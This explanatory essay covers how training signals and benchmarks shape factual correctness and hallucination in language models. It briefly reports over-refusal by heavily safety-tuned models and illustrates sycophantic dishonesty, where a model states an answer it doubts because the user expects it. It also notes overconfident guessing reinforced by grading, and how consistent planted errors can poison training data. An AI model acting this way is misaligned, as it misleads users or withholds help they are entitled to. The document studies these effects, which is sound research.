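# Sources of supervision for factual correctness in language model training

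## What it takes to train a model towards true statements

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or part of a word), based on the text so far. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. A likely string of tokens may be true or false. A statement is factually correct if it matches how things are, regardless of who believes it. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as knowledge.

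Developers train a model by computing a number from its output, either a loss they want to lower or a reward they want to raise, and adjusting the model's parameters to improve that number. Any such number is a supervision signal. It can push the model towards true statements only to the extent that it correlates with truth, and that correlation has to come from outside this calculation, such as from a person who looked up the answer or a program that produced a result. The oracle is whatever the developers trust to determine whether an output is correct, which may be an answer key, an expert, a program or the world. A verifier is a procedure that applies an oracle automatically.

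### Correctness, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

An invented example helps distinguish four related ideas. Ingrid Solheim was a village schoolteacher born on 14 March 1871. The only web page that gives this date is a volunteer's transcript of the parish register. A user asks a model for her birthday.

The answer "14 March" is correct even if the model guessed it. Truthfulness means not asserting what one does not know, so it rules out a lucky guess. A model with no information about Solheim is truthful if it abstains by replying that it does not know. A model is honest when it says what it believes, where "belief" is shorthand for the answer to which it gives the most probability. If the volunteer misread the register and typed "4 March", a model that learned this date from the transcript and repeats it is honest but wrong. A model that gives 4 March the most probability, but answers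 "14 March" because the user seems to expect it, is dishonest even though its answer is correct.

Calibration is measured over many answers. A model is well calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives 70% probability, about 70% are true. A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. For example, a model that gives each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365 for every stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find out when a birthday is. Calibration is useful for deciding when to abstain, because a model with reliable probabilities can withhold answers that are likely to be wrong.

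Rewarding a model for honesty requires some access to what it believes, while rewarding it for correctness requires access to the fact itself, in this case Solheim's actual birthday.

### One birthday through the stages of training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The loss is the cross-entropy:

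L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that came next, and p is the probability the model gave it. For simplicity, we treat the whole date as one token. If the model gives all 365 days equal probability after the words "Ingrid Solheim was born on", the loss on the date is log 365, or about 5.9. Once it gives 14 March a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next in proportion to 1 − p, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability.

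No term in this formula refers to Solheim. Training favours the true date because the priest who kept the register and the volunteer who copied it recorded it correctly. If the volunteer had typed "4 March", the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of 4 March. If no page gives the date, the model will still tend to produce one, because it has processed many sentences in which a date follows "was born on". Statistical theory gives a lower bound on the errors that pretraining leaves on such facts.

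In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example questions with good answers, often by paying people to write them, and apply the same cross-entropy loss to the answer tokens. An annotator who finds the transcript writes "14 March 1871". Another who is short of time may write a half-remembered date or say they don't know. The loss trains the model to imitate any of these answers, so this stage favours true statements only if the annotator checked.

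In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Two scoring methods are most common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that developers have fitted to people's preferences between pairs of answers. A rater comparing "14 March" with "9 June" as Solheim's birthday cannot tell which is correct without looking it up. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the output or compares it with a reference answer, so somebody must have already found the birthday and written it down. An answer that is attached to a training example in advance and treated as correct is called a label.

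The update rule in both cases is a policy gradient. For a question q and sampled answers y₁ to yₙ, the parameters θ move in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | q)

where ∇ log p(yᵢ | q) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer yᵢ more probable, and Aᵢ, its advantage, is a positive or negative weight. With every Aᵢ equal to 1, this would be the cross-entropy update again, with the model's own answers in place of human text. All the information about which answers are good sits in the advantages.

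A common way to compute them is the group-relative advantage, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with an algorithm named GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model samples four answers for Solheim's birthday and one matches the reference answer. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some implementations divide by n − 1 for the variance, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The four advantages sum to zero, and the update shifts probability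 from the three wrong dates to the right one. Practical versions also limit the size of each step, and many penalise drift from the starting model.

If all four samples are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator 0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all four advantages are 0 and the question contributes no update. Four right answers also produce no update. The rule therefore works on questions that the model gets right only some of the time. A model that picks Solheim's birthday at random from 365 days has about a 1.1% chance of at least one hit in four tries, so roughly 99 groups in 100 produce no update. Even a group of 64 samples would contain a hit only 16% of the time. The correct date is in the answer key, but the model can learn it from the reward only when a sample happens to match. If the designers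 also give an abstention a different reward from a wrong date, the model can at least learn to stop guessing.

Dividing by the spread also magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose a preference model gives rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 because one answer has a slightly more assured tone. The advantages are again about +1.73 and −0.58, so a negligible difference in style moves the parameters about as far as the difference between a true date and a false one. A mistake in the answer key does similar harm, because if the key lists 4 March, that date gets the +1.73 advantage and training makes the true date less likely.

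### What to ask of a source of supervision

The update rules work the same way whether or not a statement is true, so what a training method teaches about truth depends on where its numbers come from, including who or what did the checking. Solheim's birthday was checked by a parish priest, at one or two removes, and any later signal about it is worthless unless it can be traced back to the register. The effort of checking also matters because training needs very many examples. An annotator may take several minutes to look up one obscure date, whereas a program can compare two dates in almost no time once somebody has supplied the reference.

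Sources of supervision also differ in which claims they can check. A program can test whether a number is prime but not when a schoolteacher was born, and an archive of registers cannot show whether a new drug works.

The pattern of the errors also matters. Scattered errors differ from case to case, while shared errors follow one pattern across many cases, as with a popular misconception or a biased grader. Suppose a thousand web pages give a birthday for somebody better known than Solheim, and 600 of them are wrong. If those 600 are independent slips spread over the other 364 days, each wrong date appears on one or two pages and the right date on 400. A model that reproduces the proportions in the text will still give the right date the highest probability, by a wide margin. If the 600 all copied one mistaken obituary, the same model will favor the wrong date, and collecting more pages of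 the same kind will not help. The error rate is 60% in both cases, so a source with many scattered errors can be better to train on than a source with fewer shared ones.

### How factual correctness is measured

Measuring a model's factual correctness, like training for it, requires a way to determine which answers are correct. The usual test is a list of short questions with reference answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent drew the questions from authoritative publications, revised or discarded ambiguous ones, and filtered for difficulty. The model is tested without a search engine or documents, and is told to answer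 only if confident and to prefer no answer to a wrong one.

A second model then compares each reply with the reference answer and puts it in one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0 million" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the number of replies in each class, in that order, Jackson and colleagues define:

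Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer. The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A guess therefore raises the expected index only if it has a better than even chance of being right, whereas on plain accuracy any guess is worth making. Awkwardly, a model that always abstains scores 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

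SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers cleaned up from an earlier OpenAI benchmark, penalizes guessing less. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Another guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 50% gains from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right.

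Only three models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience when it appeared in November 2025. Accuracy has risen a great deal since. By September 2026, the top index in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the top accuracy was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October, the firm changed the question set. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, omits those that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, and gives scores that are not directly comparable with the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score (the new name for the index) of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The new set lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise.

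Any two of the three measures determine the third, because the index equals 100 × [accuracy − (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate]. Each figure marked ≈ below was calculated from the rounded values of the other two measures.

| Model | Question set and date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index or net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 81% | ≈ −10 |
| Grok 4 | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 64% | ≈ 0 |
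| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | 36% | ≈ 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, late 2026 | 79% | ≈ 57% | 67 |

### Why the model that knows most may hallucinate often

The last row of the table looks odd because the model with the best recall on the list gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked first on the benchmark in late October, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it does not get right.

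Knowing facts and declining to guess are separate abilities, so two models with identical knowledge can score very differently. Suppose each model's best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of 100 questions and a 20% chance on the other 40. The first model always answers, so it can expect 65 correct answers (57 + 8) and 35 wrong ones, for an index of 30 and a hallucination rate of 100%. The second abstains on the 40 hard questions and can expect 57 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, for an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 7%. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would still put the first model ahead by eight points. Jackson and colleagues, following earlier work, argue that tests that reward guessing over abstention reinforce overconfidence in the later stages of training.

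Accuracy and hallucination rate can change separately from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, but it answered, rather than declined, 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two changes cancelled out in the index.

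A high hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a given answer is likely to be false. On the first question set, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which makes about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 67% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, gave about 24. But of the answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 26% of Fable 5.1's. A model that knows little loses few correct answers by declining to answer, and the lowest hallucination rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

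How much weight to give each ability depends on how the model will be used, and the benchmark's publisher weights them differently in two of its scores. A model with Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of about 68% to match Fable 5.2 on the net score. In the publisher's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%, the same model would need only about 52%.

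All these figures depend on reference answers that are only as reliable as the publications behind them, and on a grading model whose habitual errors can affect the scores of every model in the ranking. Jackson and colleagues chose the grader that agreed best with human grading among those they tried. Coverage is also narrow by design, because every question must have one short answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AA-Omniscience under the same heading as the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard, although that leaderboard ranks models on the different task of summarising a supplied document without adding anything the document does not support.

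People can judge a wider range of claims, but they cost much more. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, including some on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current. Several also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different rules. This is a shared error in the sense above, because asking another chatbot would often have confirmed it.

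## Learning facts by predicting web text

Pretraining teaches a model many facts, even though the loss rewards it for matching text, including the many false things people write. This happens for two reasons. First, true statements recur because independent writers describe the same world, while their errors mostly differ, except for shared misconceptions. Second, knowing a fact helps the model predict more than the sentences that state it. A model that has learned that Marie Curie was born in 1867 will do better on pages that give her age at her first Nobel Prize (36) or at her death in 1934 (66), while a wrong year would help only on pages that repeat the mistake.

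Predicting web text needs no labels, since the next token on the page is the answer. A training run on 1.7 trillion tokens also supplies about 1.7 trillion small corrections, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer. The model is corrected even when it would almost never have produced the right token, so it can learn Solheim's birthday from the transcript without first guessing it by chance.

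Most of the corrections a model gets from predicting web text have little to do with facts, and a model that predicts text well can still generate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about what a named woman had for lunch last Tuesday, and why. People often post such sentences, so a good predictor must give them some probability, but nearly every one that a model makes up will be false.

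### Repetition, size and recall

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. They could do this for OLMo-7B because both the model and its training corpus are public. They took 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object, such as France and Paris. By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. In English, predicting that the model would recall facts found in at least 108 documents and miss the rest was right 82% of the time. English recall reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the next 1.5 trillion. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in languages such as Catalan,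 mostly names it had picked up from English text.

Size matters as well as repetition. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service compared the resulting 8,913 references with bibliographic databases, field by field, and a language model judged their relevance. The product of the two scores is a quality between 0 and 1. For the 16 dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token), the best fit was

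quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for its share of the training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Multiplying the parameters by ten raises the score as much as multiplying the literature by about 1,600.

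The two variables explain 60% of the variance across the 16 models, and size alone explains 42%. Within single model families, they explain 74% to 94%, but two of the four families have only three models each, and a straight line fits three points easily. Models of the same size but different training differed in quality by up to 0.23, which neither variable can account for.

Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with a signal-to-noise argument. Suppose a network stores each fact as a direction in a space of N dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, the directions must overlap, so reading out one fact also picks up a little of the others as noise. For random directions the typical overlap is about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the noise. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and the model recalls the fact when its signal exceeds the noise.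 Taking the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio turns it into the sum in the formula.

The argument assumes three power laws: signal strength grows as a power of a fact's frequency, usable dimensions as a power of parameter count, and frequency as a power of the size of the topic's literature. The study measures only their combined effect, so it cannot test them separately. The logistic curve is a convenient choice that does not follow from the theory. S also does not separate how often text repeats each fact from how many facts the topic has. The formula is therefore better evidence that model size and fact frequency matter than it is for any explanation of why they matter.

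The kinds of errors change with model size. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, filled in templates, and eight of its nine political science references were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Mid-sized models often found a real paper but got the journal or date wrong. Larger models correctly cited more obscure work. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Even the best performer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues extrapolate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded coefficients give closer to 33 trillion, and both figures are far outside the range of the data. The lead author co-founded the service used to check the references, but the four co-authors ran the comparison with human raters,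 who agreed with the service 94% of the time and found no fabricated references that it had accepted.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reaches a similar result with short questions. Across 93 open-weight models tested on facts of increasing obscurity, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91). This fit probably overstates the relationship, because Li removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. More surprisingly, Li found no significant gain over time in factual accuracy per parameter across 100 models with known release dates, although reasoning ability per parameter has been doubling every few months. Arbitrary facts, such as the founding year of a small museum, can't be shortened the way a calculation can.

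Both studies also looked at mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. In these models, total parameter count predicted recall better than the number of parameters active on each token (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41 in Li's data). Recall therefore seems to depend more on storage capacity than on computation per token.

The usually quoted estimate of how much a language model can store, two bits per parameter, comes from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on synthetic facts under ideal training. A birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so at that rate a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 1.6 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else. In 2025 Morris and colleagues put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both numbers are upper limits on factual storage, since a real model also has to store grammar and methods of reasoning.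 *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rules and isolated facts share a fixed information budget, learning the rules leaves less for the facts. In the paper's small experiments, adding examples that combined known facts did not always help a model tell isolated facts from falsehoods, and the competition between rules and facts affected larger models less.

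### The Is-It-Valid argument

Even with unlimited storage, a model could not learn a person's birthday from web text that never states it. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that fits its training text well will still make up such dates, at a rate one can estimate from the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to prompts, abstentions and other kinds of error by comparing writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one.

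Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. The training text follows a distribution p that contains only valid statements. This assumption favors the model. The trained model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it puts on E.

Now set a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly from E, and the task is to say which are which. Any language model can take this test. Count x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of items that this rule gets wrong. The result is

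err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. The first kind occurs when the rule accepts an error. Each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the rule accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, twice that weight. So the model generates accepted errors at a rate at least twice their contribution to err_iiv.

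Second, the rule may reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share b of the training text, and so b/2 of the test. All the training text is valid, so b is also the total probability that the training distribution assigns below the threshold. By the definition of δ, the model must assign at least b − δ there. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, must fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

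The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. With prompts, it becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of errors for any question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to remove. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 70% of the training text, but the model assigns them only 60% of its probability. Scaling up all their probabilities by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, and the slope of the loss in that direction has magnitude δ. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training will bring δ close to zero.

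### When 20% of birthdays appear once

To get an error rate from the inequality, we need err_iiv for facts that follow no pattern. Take a person whose birthday is missing from the training data. The model's probabilities cannot depend on the true date, so we can treat that date as drawn at random after training. If the rule accepts 10 of the 365 dates, it rejects the true one with probability 355/365 and accepts on average 10/365 of the false ones. The test weights true and false dates equally, so the rule's expected error rate is half of 355/365 + 10/365, which is one half. The result is the same for any number of accepted dates. The factor of 2 in the inequality turns this one half into 1, so the model's error rate must be at least the share of birthday questions whose answers were missing from the training data, apart from the small terms.

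Nobody can count the facts missing from a corpus, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates them. If one statement is removed at random, its fact is absent from the remainder exactly when the corpus stated it only once. The share of statements that appear once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will be new. Solheim's birthday is a singleton because it appears on only one web page. The model may well have memorised it, which is consistent with the theorem. Her page is evidence of how many other schoolteachers have no page.

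With sr for the singleton rate and N for the number of training statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The correction terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model must err on at least 18% of birthday questions, less δ. (With only 10,000 statements the last correction would be 90%, and the bound would say nothing.) The floor is also nearly the best possible. A model that memorises every date in the corpus and guesses uniformly on the others is calibrated and errs only slightly more often than the bound requires.

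The theorem allows for a model that avoids errors by abstaining. Suppose the training text answers birthday questions 95% of the time and a model always replies "I don't know". That reply has a probability of 1 under the model and 0.05 in the text, so δ is 0.95 and the bound drops below zero. A question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which declines all other questions, would never hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it would be a poor model of web text.

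The singleton bound also doesn't apply to systematic facts such as sums, which a model can get right by learning the rule, or to facts that the text repeats, such as references to published papers. Kalai and Vempala note that even an uncited article tends to appear on CVs, university pages and several indexes, so inventing references is not statistically necessary. However, the models that Smith and colleagues tested did invent references.

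### Objections and later results

Limited memory may explain the invented references. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a closed world in which the training data contains every true claim and everything else counts as false. A model with enough memory could reject any claim it had not seen in training. When memory is too limited and error is measured by cross-entropy, the best strategy is to be highly confident in all the true claims and equally confident in some of the false ones. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about everything, would waste memory. Guo and Li saw the same tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in language models fine-tuned on real book numbers.

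Xu and colleagues show that if a model accepts every true claim and has R bits of information per fact, it must accept at least a fraction 2^(−R) of the false ones (in the limit where true claims are rare). With five bits per fact, it accepts at least 1 in 32 false claims, and each further bit halves this minimum. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false claims accepted only by rejecting some true ones too. In practice, both causes can operate at once, and *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) gives a single bound with one term for facts absent from the training data and another for facts the model stored too imprecisely.

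Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that calibration matters less than how much probability a model puts on statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a new statement is almost certainly false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Miscalibration helps only if it stops the model from producing new statements. They also fix a weakness in the 2024 result, one version of which became vacuous for a large enough corpus. However, their argument about new statements depends heavily on the equal-likelihood assumption. That assumption suits birthdays, but a model that has learned Curie's birth and death dates can calculate her age at death even if no training document states it.

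Another line of work argues from computability theory that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this conclusion but shows that a suitable algorithm and enough good data can make the probability of meeting such an input arbitrarily small. This is an existence proof, and it doesn't show whether anyone could collect the data.

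In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on film facts and varied the singleton rate. The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. They then deliberately increased miscalibration in a small model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in its fine-tuning on invented biographies. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40% because the model produced well-rehearsed facts more often when writing freely, not because it had learned more. Its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, although early repetition helped them a little, so the method may not carry over to larger models.

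Besides missing and blurred facts, errors can come from a model failing to use a fact it has stored. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of recent models. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own, so perhaps it had relied on a more familiar association instead.

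### What a pretrained model can tell about its own reliability

The small δ is useful because a model's probabilities can show that it hasn't learned a fact, as when it gives every date about the same probability of being a stranger's birthday. The reader loses this information when the program draws one date and prints it without its probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (assuming the day comes first, as they had requested). All three were wrong, which a reader who saw them together could have suspected because they disagreed.

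The best-known evidence that pretraining produces calibrated probabilities comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse. Kalai and colleagues see this as expected once training stops minimising cross-entropy, and they argue separately that common grading methods reward guessing. The GPT-4 result is limited, because picking among four given options is easier than judging one's own free-form answer. A small δ is also a weak guarantee, because it checks only the totals on either side of a single threshold, not each individual probability.

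Tests by Artificial Analysis showed that recent models differ widely in how readily they guess. Models can also be too cautious. Li found that heavily safety-tuned models can refuse questions they could otherwise have answered, amounting to tens of percentage points.

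## What happens when the text is wrong

The Is-It-Valid bound assumes that the training text contains only true statements, but real text also contains mistakes. If a false claim is rarer than the true one, frequency alone favours the truth. The outcome is less obvious when the two are equally common.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this case by training small language models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, a program picked a random mistake for each problem, so 6x + 15 − 4x might come out as 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

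Krestnikov scored each model by the share of probability it gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the program could have written for that problem. The corpus contains one right and one wrong solution to each problem, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions were possible. A higher score means that training made the correct solution more likely than its frequency in the corpus.

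With scattered errors, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%. The three smaller models scored below 50%, but this doesn't mean that they preferred errors, because very small models spread probability over strings they never saw in training. Even after training on a related corpus with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model put 36% of the probability on wrong answers, compared with 0.3% for the 86-million-parameter model. The size at which a preference for correct text appears depends on the corpus. On a second corpus, where each text was either right or wrong and problems did not come in contradictory pairs, the share at 86 million parameters was almost the same (59.4%), but the preference was already visible at 12 million (57.6%).

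With shared errors, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. This was slightly under half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, its share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

### Why the usual test overstates the effect

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, about the average in this corpus, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which error goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution wins every pairwise comparison because it is 12 times as likely as any single wrong one, but half of the solutions the model samples are still wrong.

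The table shows how much the choice of measure matters in Krestnikov's main experiment. At 86 million parameters, the excess over 50% is 9 points when all possible errors count, 28 points when only the one error in the corpus counts, and 37 points when measured by the number of pairs won.

| Parameters | Scattered errors: share against all possible errors | Scattered errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Scattered errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Shared errors: share |
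|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The splitting of errors is still useful in practice. It can let a birthday given correctly on 400 pages beat 600 scattered wrong dates, which helps a model that always outputs its most probable answer. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions this way, the one trained on scattered errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on shared errors got 35.5%. But the splitting gives no reason to think that training itself favours truth.

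### The compression hypothesis and its failure

The paper's title comes from the idea its experiments were meant to prove. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding a short encoding of the training text. One compact set of rules generates all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to store random errors one by one, so a model trained to compress might favour the correct solutions. On this view, the more complicated a false system of rules is, the more strongly training should select against it.

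Krestnikov tested this in two ways. One experiment increased the number of false rules, with the rule for each problem drawn at random. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. The other experiment used a single false rule that added an offset to a product, taken from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. A longer table takes more information to describe. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, while its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov treats both experiments as negative controls that show how far a pairwise measure can rise with no change in preference, and presents compression as the motivation for the work but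 no longer as a finding.

The offset experiment also produced an exception to the main result on shared errors. A table with one entry is a single false rule, yet the correct solution kept 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Probability split among different wrong answers can't explain this, since each problem has only one. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

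Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more than the rule's length. In another set of corpora, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets was used to produce the wrong answer. A model can learn to look up that digit. For models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 43% to 45% with these errors and 55% to 57% with random ones. The lower figures may overstate the harm, because the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the corpus. The remaining probability went to other wrong answers, so the models may just have been less sure of their arithmetic.

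The frequency of a shared error strongly affects whether a model prefers it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a small model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Krestnikov found something similar in ordinary prose after changing names consistently in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. These results come from one author's experiments, mostly in mathematics, on models far smaller than commercial ones. If these results hold more widely, someone who deliberately corrupts training data can mislead a model more easily than someone who makes careless mistakes, because planted claims can be made to agree with one another. Shared errors cause a related problem in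 reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its answers agree with one another.

### Common misconceptions and truthful personas

Popular misconceptions are a common kind of error that many texts share. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether blood type affects personality. The best model they tested was truthful on 58%, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions better. In a 2022 follow-up, Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness rose again in still larger models.

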